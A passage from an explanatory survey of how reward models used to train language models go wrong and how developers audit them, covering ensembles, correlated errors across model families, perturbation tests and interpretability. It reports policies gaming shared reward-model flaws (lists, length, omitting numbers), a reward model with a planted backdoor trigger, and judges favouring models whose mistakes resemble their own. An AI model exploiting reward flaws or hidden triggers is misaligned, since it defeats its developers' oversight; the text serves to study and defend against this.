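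These gains are large, but the experiment's design favours ensembles. The labels came from the gold model with random flips added, so they contained no consistent bias for all five members to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion by pretraining the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then trained five reward models per task from each pretrained model.

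All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out data, but when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. In one best-of-n test on summaries, those chosen by a single reward model beat the unoptimized policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members did not. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have missed some flaws. When a separate language model judged the policies trained with reinforcement learning, it detected more overoptimization.

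Even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately, they all rewarded some of the same flaws. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after the policy was trained on the ensemble, roughly half of its responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and avoided getting numbers wrong by leaving them out.

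Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensemble members fitting the same comparisons can differ on close cases but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. If all five scores are too high, taking the lowest does not correct the error. Optimization pushes the policy towards responses far from the training data, as Gao and colleagues argued when they explained the fall in gold reward.

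### How much a search can exploit

Best-of-n sampling looks for high scores, so it also tends to find large errors. Afrin and Shihab limit the damage with a bound. If v is the variance of the average's error, the chosen response's average score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2v log n)

plus any constant for the prompt. The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best of the n responses, is at most twice this amount, and the constant doesn't affect it.

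With s² = 1 and n = 16, the bound on the excess is 2.35 for a single model, 1.05 for five independent models, and 1.94 for five models with a correlation of 0.6. If the developer raises n from 16 to 59 because the correlated ensemble seems safer, its bound rises to 2.35, the single-model value at n = 16.

The bound assumes that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, which nobody can infer from the variance alone. It also assumes that the search doesn't steer towards responses the ensemble overrates. It still holds if each new response depends on earlier scores, provided that, given everything seen so far, the errors still average zero and meet the same limit on large errors. Training a policy can easily break that condition. In simulations with normal errors across 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, the excess never exceeded 56% of its bound,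 and the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding how ensemble size and search trade off than for predicting the size of the excess or the loss.

### Anchors and their own errors

To use the bound, a developer needs to know v, which requires an anchor. Suppose the anchor is a stronger reward model outside the ensemble. Subtracting its score from each member's score gives that member's apparent error. But if the anchor rates a response 1 point too low, every member's apparent error is 1 point too high, so the developer can't distinguish the anchor's mistake from an error that all the members share.

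If the anchor's mistakes have variance τ² and are unrelated to the members' errors, they add τ² to the estimate of v and leave disagreement unchanged. Afrin and Shihab simulated four models with a correlation of 0.5, for which the true v is 0.625. The estimate was 0.621 with a perfect anchor and 1.626 when τ² was 1, so an auditor would have blamed the ensemble for errors that came mostly from the anchor.

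A second anchor can fix this. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two anchors' errors. The auditor calculates the average score's apparent error against each anchor, ē − a₁ and ē − a₂, and takes the covariance of the two, which is

Var(ē) − Cov(ē, a₁) − Cov(ē, a₂) + Cov(a₁, a₂)

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's, the last three terms are zero and only the true v remains. In the simulation, this estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 no matter how noisy the anchors were.

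The correction depends on the anchors' errors being independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. If the anchors share errors only with each other, the ensemble looks worse than it is. Sharing the ensemble's errors is more dangerous. In the simulated case, half of each model's error variance is common to all four models. If both anchors also contained that common error, it would cancel in both subtractions, and the estimate would fall from 0.625 to 0.125. The tutoring company would have this problem if it used two panels of hurried labellers as anchors, because both would share its reward models' bias toward confident answers. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge.

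### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also audited public reward models built from three language model families: DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral. Two small policies generated up to 32 responses to each prompt, and a reward model from a fourth family, Llama, served as the anchor. Four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure could be too low because of noise in the anchor, or too high because of errors the anchor shared with the ensemble.

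With 32 responses, the chosen response's score exceeded the anchor's by 33% less for one policy and 46% less for the other when four reward models were used instead of one. The loss in quality fell by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can therefore make its scores much less inflated without choosing much better responses. These comparisons don't separate the effect of having more models from the effect of which models were added.

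A later audit removed that confusion by testing all 31 combinations of five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. The policy was weak, and only about 3% of its solutions were correct. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of problems for which a correct solution was chosen by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The plain average chose a correct solution for 12 of the 120 test problems, although 44 problems had at least one correct solution among their 32 candidates. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement chose a correct solution for one more problem. No rule chose reliably better or worse than the plain average, so this small test did not reproduce the clear advantage that Coste and colleagues found for cautious rules under label noise.

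The choice of anchor mattered a great deal. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that scored higher with one tended to score lower with the other. The estimated loss in quality on open-ended prompts was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. These numbers can't establish which estimate is closer to the truth, and developers have no verifier for open-ended prompts to settle the question.

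Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guarantee, using 80 pairs of solutions. The median estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but allowing for sampling error added about 0.61, which made the guarantee useless in all 855 cases they tried. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Errors shared across model families

Developers might combine models from different companies in the hope that their errors will be independent. Several recent studies have measured how independent these errors are, mostly using language models that answer questions or act as judges rather than trained scalar reward models.

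*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

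Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones on this task and 1.99 on preference comparisons from RewardBench. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Shared difficulty explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

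Two other studies compare models within and across families. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) covers mathematics and science questions, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tests 15 recent models on several benchmarks. The last column below applies the formula for the equivalent number of independent models to five models from different families.

| Test | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Five models across families are worth |
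|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Chen, four easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| Chen, one harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.7 |

Mixing model families helps a little. It helps more when the alternative is asking one model repeatedly, for which *LLMs as a Jury* reports a correlation of 0.68. But five models from different families would be worth no more than about two independent models in any of these tests. People do better on Kohli's task, where ten annotators were worth between four and six independent ones.

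Even an accurate correlation can understate the danger, because it describes pairs of models, whereas an ensemble fails completely when all its members fail together. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, exactly as if their errors were independent. All three might still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none:

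| Quarter of the questions | Models that are wrong, first case | Models that are wrong, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A only | A and B |
| 3 | B only | A and C |
| 4 | C only | B and C |

Chen proves the general result and shows that it matters in practice. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2%, about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it was clearly greater than chance would explain.

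A policy can learn to exploit weaknesses that the reward models share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average verdict of four language models from different families, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

Shared errors also make it hard to find a good judge to check the ensemble against, because a judge left out of the ensemble can still make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's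 answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

### Choosing which cases to send to people

If people can check only some responses, they might start with the ones on which the models disagree. The best evidence comes from Kohli's panel. The majority was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the 681 where at least one dissented. People checking the disputed items would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, compared with about 191 in a random selection of the same size, but they would have had to check two thirds of all items. They would also have missed 29 errors on which all nine judges agreed. If the judges had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

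Disagreement can also be used to choose which comparisons to label for training, but the evidence for this use is mixed. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of nearly 93,000, and the resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on a random selection. They point out that an earlier study of simulated robots and Atari games found a benefit in about three quarters of its tasks, using reward models that did not start from a pretrained language model. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* trains models that judge each step of a solution, and finds that disagreement adds useful information to a single model's own uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab used DPO to train policies on prompts that either produced high disagreement or were chosen at random. A held-out judge scored the high-disagreement version 0.023 higher on average,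 but with only three training runs the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069.

Reward models can disagree about a comparison because people disagree about it, which partly explains the weak results. Another label on such a comparison is nearly random and does little to improve the reward model. Gleave and Irving tried to separate this kind of uncertainty from the kind that more data would reduce, but their ensemble estimated the reducible kind too poorly to help.

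Disagreement can also warn a developer that a policy has moved away from the data. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained their policies, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policies' responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A developer could track this agreement during training and collect new labels when it drops. This would not reliably catch flaws like the lists, because the members all rewarded them.

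The only way to find those flaws is to check some responses on which the models agree. If people review a random sample of 100 and find nine errors, the error rate across all the responses on which the models agree is probably between 4% and 16%. This works only if the reviewers can spot the errors, which the tutoring company's hurried labellers could not.

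## Controlled changes to the text a reward model scores

A developer can find some of the errors that human reviewers miss by making an edit whose effect on a response's quality is obvious, then comparing the scores before and after. A paraphrase should leave the score unchanged, and an inserted mistake should lower it. Any other result shows an error in the reward model, even if the developer doesn't know the true score of either version.

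### Invariance and directional tests

An invariance test changes something that should not affect the score, such as the layout, and checks that the score stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should raise or lower the score, such as flipping a sign in a calculation, and checks that the score moves in that direction. Developers need both, because a reward model that gave every response a 5 would pass every invariance test. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a software library for testing language models that act as judges, generates both kinds of test from an existing benchmark.

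If two versions of a response are equally good and their scores differ by 0.5, at least one of the scores is off by 0.25 or more. But equal scores are only weak evidence that the scores are correct, since both could be wrong by the same amount.

Directional tests have exposed large failures in language models used as judges. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) damaged 2,400 answers in 22 ways and showed them to five models. On average, the models missed the drop in quality more than half the time, though they did better with a reference answer. Newer judges may do better. *RubricRobustness* applies the same idea to automatic graders that follow a checklist written by experts. It reverses statements in an answer, deletes parts of it, or pads it with irrelevant text.

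### A pair that differs only in length

The company with the homework tutor could test for a length bias using two versions of the correct solution to the dice problem. The long version only adds a sentence that repeats something the short one already explains. If the reward model scores the short version 1.0 and the long one 1.5, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that labellers will pick the long version 62% of the time.

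To find out where the bias came from, the company can show many such pairs to people. If they also pick the long version 62% of the time, the reward model has correctly learned a preference that the company may not want. If they pick it half the time, the reward model has a bias that its labellers don't share.

Writing these pairs by hand is slow, so testers usually ask a language model to rewrite existing responses. The rewrites often change more than the tester asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else it was supposed to change. Suppose somebody typed the short solution carelessly, and the typos cost it 0.8 points:

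| Version | Length | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Short | Yes | 0.2 |
| First rewrite, to make it longer | Long | No | 1.5 |
| Second rewrite, to make it short again | Short | No | 1.0 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that extra length raises the score by 1.3 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, 0.5, because neither contains typos. Reber and colleagues' method averages this second comparison over many responses. It also estimates the effects of lengthening short answers and shortening long ones separately, because they can differ.

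Rewriting twice provably gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of everything else. Rewrites that change length can violate the first assumption. A language model asked to lengthen the solution might add a useful check of the answer, then delete it when asked to shorten the solution. If the check is worth 0.6 points and the rewrites score 2.1 and 1.0, the company would credit length with the full 1.1-point difference, including the 0.6 points from the check. Somebody has to read a sample of the rewrites to notice this.

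### reWordBench

Another way to cancel unwanted effects is to make the same change to both responses in a pair and check whether the reward model still ranks them in the same order. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses this method because few changes leave quality exactly the same. Putting responses in quotation marks might make them slightly worse, for example, but it should affect both by about the same amount. However, the method can't detect a reward model that adds a point to anything in quotation marks, because both responses gain the point. Measuring a general preference for length or flattery requires changing only one response.

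Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to items from the original RewardBench. Some followed fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitated everyday noise, with typos, paraphrases, or a translation into Spanish and back. A third group targeted particular subjects. All ten reward models they tested had done well on RewardBench, but both scalar and generative ones lost substantial accuracy on the transformed items. Some of the more adversarial transformations pushed accuracy below chance. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

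The mathematics items show that a reward model can do well on a benchmark for the wrong reason. Every correct solution gave its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one put it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The format had clearly helped the model, but it wasn't the only thing the model relied on, or accuracy would have fallen close to zero.

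They also tried to train a more robust reward model. For each response y in a set of human ratings, they generated a paraphrase ỹ and minimized

(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the human rating. The second term penalizes the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table compares the result with a reward model trained without that term.

| Part of the benchmark | Standard: original → transformed | With paraphrase penalty: original → transformed |
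|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Mathematics and coding | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy even for transformations very different from paraphrasing. But this reduction overstates the benefit, because the penalized model was less accurate on the original items. On difficult chat, the loss shrank from about 16.5 points to 8.7, and more than half of that improvement came from the lower starting accuracy. Accuracy on the transformed items is a better measure, and it rose by three to four points in every category except safety, where it fell.

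Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, and a language model judged the penalized model's choices better in up to 59% of comparisons. The same language model had written the paraphrases used in training, so part of this advantage could come from both models scoring similar phrasing highly.

Later work finds similar weaknesses. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), restyling the responses degraded reward models' performance more than adding noise to the prompts. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models that judge a robot's behaviour against a written instruction, and finds that rewording the instruction can change which behaviour scores higher. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases only partly solved the problem and required more queries. Training the models to score a behaviour similarly across paraphrases worked better.

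### Padding and reordering a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which gives a policy more ways to raise its reward without improving its answer. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on 4,687 mathematical solutions. They had used a language model to insert errors into about half of the solutions they generated. They changed the solutions in three ways that should preserve correctness: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and adding phrases such as "clearly".

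If a reward model averages its scores for the steps in a solution, adding restatements raises the solution's score whenever they score higher than the existing average. Suppose a correct solution has four steps averaging 0.6 and a wrong one has four averaging 0.4. Adding four restatements that score 0.9 each raises the wrong solution's average to 0.65, above the correct one's.

Shihab and colleagues measure two kinds of damage, inflation (the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%) and the fall in the correlation between scores and correctness. Doubling every score would inflate all of them without changing the correlation. Shuffling the scores among solutions would destroy the correlation but leave the average score the same.

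Math-Shepherd's scores had a correlation of only 0.381 with correctness before any changes to the text. The correlation fell by 0.128 with padding and by 0.152 with reordering. Reordering also inflated 32.8% of Math-Shepherd's scores, and padding inflated 47.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's. These shares may overstate the problem, because a rise from 0.020 to 0.023 counts as inflation but a rise from 0.80 to 0.87 does not.

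The results also depend on whether the changes preserved correctness. Three annotators checked 500 altered solutions and found the reasoning no longer valid in 11.3% of the reordered ones, compared with 3.6% of the padded ones and 1.1% of those with confident phrases. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions that the annotators found, but the annotators saw only a sample. Some invalid reorderings probably remained, and a reward model would be right to score those lower, so the padding results are easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues' paraphrases raise the same concern, since people checked only a small number of them.

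### Changes that only seem irrelevant

A tester can also be wrong about which features of a response should affect its score. *RMGAP* (2026) contains prompts that call for a particular style. One asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, which calls for a terse, formal response, and another asks for an explanation for a safety workshop with teenagers, where a chatty response fits better. A reward model that ignored style would do badly on these prompts. The public reward models it reports have average scores between about 54% and 70%.

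*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) tested changes to the prompt by giving three reward models identical responses to 127 questions and changing only the description of the user. The descriptions explained 7% to 30% of the variation in scores. When the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, one model's scores rose by 0.76 and another's fell by 1.12. The paper concludes that the models react arbitrarily to these descriptions.

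That conclusion may be too strong, because changing the description of the user changes the prompt, and scores for different prompts aren't comparable. If every response to the distressed user loses 1.12 points, best-of-n sampling still picks the same one. Comparing scores for one response at a time can't rule out a uniform shift like this. A better test would score at least two responses under each description and check whether which one scores highest changes.

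### Every possible one-word answer

In all these tests, someone has to choose the change. Christian and colleagues avoided this choice when they used ten reward models to score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. They tried every token in the vocabulary, including word fragments, computer code and emoji. There are about 256,000 tokens for models built from Gemma and 128,000 for those built from Llama 3. The search therefore found each model's highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers.

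For the smallest of the ten models, built from Gemma, the top of the list included several versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope", with a top score of 4.56. The bottom was mostly violent words and slurs, which scored between about −9.3 and −9.6. This ranking is broadly reasonable, but "pathologist" and "blacks" both scored −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. A reader can see that "pathologist" is misplaced without knowing its true score, and few testers would have thought to try it.

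Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between concepts, people and things that have Wikipedia pages. Across their analyses, the reward models systematically undervalued references to groups such as "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. For example, if labellers reject hateful responses that mention a group, a reward model could learn to penalize the mention as well as the hatred. The reward models also overvalued common tokens.

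The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. They distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones when the prompt asked for the greatest thing, and the pattern reversed when it asked for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues compare this with framing effects in people.

Exhaustive search quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues used an optimization method to search for high- and low-scoring longer answers and found similar patterns. But few real prompts have one-word answers, and the score of a bare word may not predict the score of an essay that discusses it.

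### Values inherited from the base model

There is no true answer to whether love or freedom is greater, but a reward model's ranking of the two should come from the people who labelled its data, not from the developer's choice of base model. Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this by scoring words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". They used 54 versions of a prompt, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst.

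Public reward models built from Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built from Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included five about communion and none about agency. For Llama-based models, the average was 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

Public reward models differ in many ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that the base model is responsible. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same settings and preference comparisons. This is an invariance test of the training process, because the labellers' preferences stay the same and only the base model changes.

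The gap between reward models built from Llama and those built from Gemma was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Switching to a different preference dataset had little effect on the gap, but adding more comparisons reduced it. With roughly 100,000 comparisons, it mostly disappeared, though reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still had a large gap between them. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its values as well.

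The difference was already present in the base models' own probabilities. To compare them, Christian and colleagues gave each token the score

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that the Gemma model gives the token as an answer and q is the probability that the Llama model does. The second factor is positive for tokens that Llama favours. The first keeps irrelevant tokens from dominating the list. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a million, the difference in logarithms is 13.8, but the weighted score is only 0.000007. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

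A likely explanation is that ordinary preference data contain few comparisons relevant to love and freedom, so training mostly leaves the base model's ordering in place. A developer can look for other such cases by training two reward models on the same data, each starting from a different base model, and checking where their rankings differ.

### Errors that the tests miss

A test finds an error only if someone tries the change that exposes it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes an extreme case, a reward model with a planted backdoor. Adding the trigger reversed 92.5% of the preferences tested, all of which the model had originally got right. A tester who didn't know the trigger could try thousands of paraphrases without finding it. Ordinary flaws can be just as hard to guess, as with the robots that opened the wrong drawer. Inspecting the model can suggest which changes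 to try. A saliency map, for instance, marks the words that most influenced a score.

Controlled changes also can't test some preferences. Suppose the tutoring company's reward model gives the same score to every paraphrase of a solution, ignores padding, and lowers the score when somebody changes 1/11 to 1/6. It might still score the full solution above the hint that the company prefers. No controlled change would reveal this, because a tester can't turn a full solution into a hint while keeping everything else the same.

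## Looking inside the reward model

A reward model can rank two responses correctly for a bad reason, and measuring its ranking accuracy won't reveal this. Developers can compare a generative reward model's written reasons with a reference explanation, but a scalar reward model outputs only a number. To find out what produced that number, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation.

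### Saliency maps and a missing goal

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, believed they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They trained reward functions for small grid worlds and Atari games by fitting them directly to the true reward, which should be easier than learning from human comparisons. They made saliency maps for the grid worlds by calculating how much the learned reward would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. For the games, they blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded the change in the learned reward.

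In one grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The true reward function locates the goal in the picture from before the move, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the picture from after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the learned function returned 1 whenever no goal was visible, and tested this with handmade pictures. The learned reward was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, although the agent had just reached the first.

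In the game Seaquest, the score display mattered most to the learned reward. The true reward was 1 whenever the player scored, so a function could predict it by detecting a change in the digits. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help, and the learned reward depended mainly on the ball.

The saliency maps suggested what the functions might be doing, and the altered pictures tested those guesses. Neither method showed how much the flaws mattered. In a new grid with two goals, the learned reward gave very different values from the true one, yet policies trained on either did almost equally well. The flaw would be disastrous in a grid containing an object that deletes all the goals, because the learned reward would lead the agent to it.

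Michaud and colleagues argue that reward functions may be easier to understand than policies, because a goal can be simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. A passenger who can't predict a driver's next turn may know that the car is going to the airport. The argument is plausible for a grid world, but reward models for language often have billions of parameters, as many as the policies they train.

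### Writing the score as a sum

The last step of a scalar reward model is much simpler than the rest. As the model reads a text, it represents each token by a list of numbers called activations. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers, and each of 32 layers adds to it twice. An attention component adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component adds the result of processing each token's list separately. If h is the final list for the last token, the reward is

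r = w·h + b

where w is a list of 4,096 learned weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Since h is the starting list plus everything the layers added, the reward is a sum too. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library based on this fact. If h₀ is the starting list, and aₗ and mₗ are what the attention and feed-forward components of layer l add, then

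r = w·h₀ + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

The sum is exact for any given text, provided that the final rescaling of the activations is treated as a fixed factor.

For example, suppose the lists have only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is 0.5. For the confident wrong answer to the dice problem, the starting list is (0.1, 0.2), the first layer adds (0.3, 0.4) and the second adds (0.8, −0.2). These contribute 0, 0.2 and 1.8 to the reward, and adding b brings the total to 2.5. The second layer contributed most of the score, but the company can't tell from this what the layer was responding to.

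A sparse autoencoder can divide the same score into parts that people may be able to name. This separate network learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. If feature i has strength fᵢ and pattern dᵢ, then h is approximately the sum of fᵢdᵢ plus a constant list, and the feature contributes fᵢ × (w·dᵢ) to the reward. The table shows how this might look for two of the tutor's responses.

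| Part of the score | Effect per unit of strength | Confident wrong answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Confident phrasing" | 2.0 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 |
| "Worked steps" | 1.0 | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0 |
| Part the features don't capture | | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Constant | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward | | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The wrong answer scores higher because of its phrasing, which the company would want to know. But a real autoencoder produces numbered features that someone has to name. The sum is also approximate and applies only to the final activations. If the autoencoder is applied to an earlier layer, the later layers may process its features nonlinearly.

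The part the features miss can be large. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) passed reward models' activations through autoencoders trained on the base model, without removing any features. This alone changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 in the first ten layers, depending on the layer. The changes were much more erratic in later layers, probably because reward training had altered those layers more.

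### Why a large contribution may have no effect

Nadaf applied the layer-by-layer sum to two public reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs for each. Most of the score seemed to come from the end of the network. The last feed-forward component was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories (helpfulness, safety and correctness).

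Activation patching tests whether a component affects the reward by replacing its output. The researcher runs the reward model on the preferred response and on the rejected one, and saves the activations. They then run it on the preferred response again, but replace one component's output with its output for the rejected response. The later layers recalculate using the replaced output, and the researcher records how much the reward changes.

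Nadaf ranked the 64 attention and feed-forward components by contribution and by the effect of patching, then correlated the rankings. The average correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so a large contribution did not predict a large effect. These averages come from only three pairs per model, one from each category. The six correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125, and the three that differed significantly from zero were all negative. Patching every component takes about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for calculating contributions.

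Two properties of the network can produce this mismatch:

- **Nonlinearity.** Suppose an early component detects confident phrasing and adds nothing to the reward directly, but a late component uses its output to add 1.8. The sum credits the early component with 0 and the late one with 1.8. Patching the early component removes the whole 1.8, because the late one no longer receives the signal.
- **Redundancy.** Suppose a backup component supplies the same 1.8 whenever the late component fails to. Patching the late component then has no effect, although its contribution was 1.8.

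*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, warns of two problems with patching: a patched state may not fit its new context, and several circuits may produce the same behaviour. Nadaf's helpfulness pair for Skywork may be an example of a poor fit. Patching the first feed-forward component changed the reward by 30.31, nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses in that category. An effect this large may mean that the patch disrupted the model's processing of the text, not that the component determines which response is better. The experiment is good evidence against treating contributions as causes, but it doesn't establish where the preference arises in either reward model.

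### Finding a bias and removing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) explains that high probe accuracy means the activations contain information about the property, not that the output depends on it. For example, a probe might identify a response's language perfectly from a reward model's activations even if the language doesn't affect the score. Researchers can test for dependence by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the score changes.

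Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. To find a direction for length, they took the average final activations for long correct solutions and subtracted the average for short correct ones. They rescaled the result to length 1, giving a direction p, and replaced h with

h − (p·h)p

This lowers the reward by (p·h) × (w·p). If a response's strength along p (p·h) is 1.5 and w·p is 0.4, the reward falls by 0.6. No layer comes after the final activations, so no backup component can compensate for the removal.

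Removing the length direction cut the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067 in an older reward model that favoured long responses. It also reduced a bias towards short responses in several newer models, which sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

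Other directions carried useful information as well as bias. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the reward models' preference for high confidence correlated with the answer being correct. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for another. Removing half as much kept the second model's correlation close to its original value.

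The method did not work for sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly without a hint from the user, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. That makes sense, because users are often right, and whether to agree with them depends on the facts of the case.

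*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated cues, successfully correcting one of them can redirect optimization towards the others. If the tutoring company removed its reward model's preference for length, the policy might start adding headings and lists instead.

### Editing scores and data with autoencoder features

Sun and colleagues used autoencoders to remove a preference for formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses, each in both Markdown and plain text with the same words. They selected the ten features that formatting strengthened most consistently and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer.

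This shows that the selected features affected the score. The autoencoder helped the researchers correct a formatting bias, but they already suspected that bias and could have measured it by scoring their paired responses, without looking inside the models.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with a general topic, safety, and searched for related features. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons and fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to the activations. They ranked the features by how much their activation differed between preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o then read the text that activated the top features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. They kept the 32 features rated 5.

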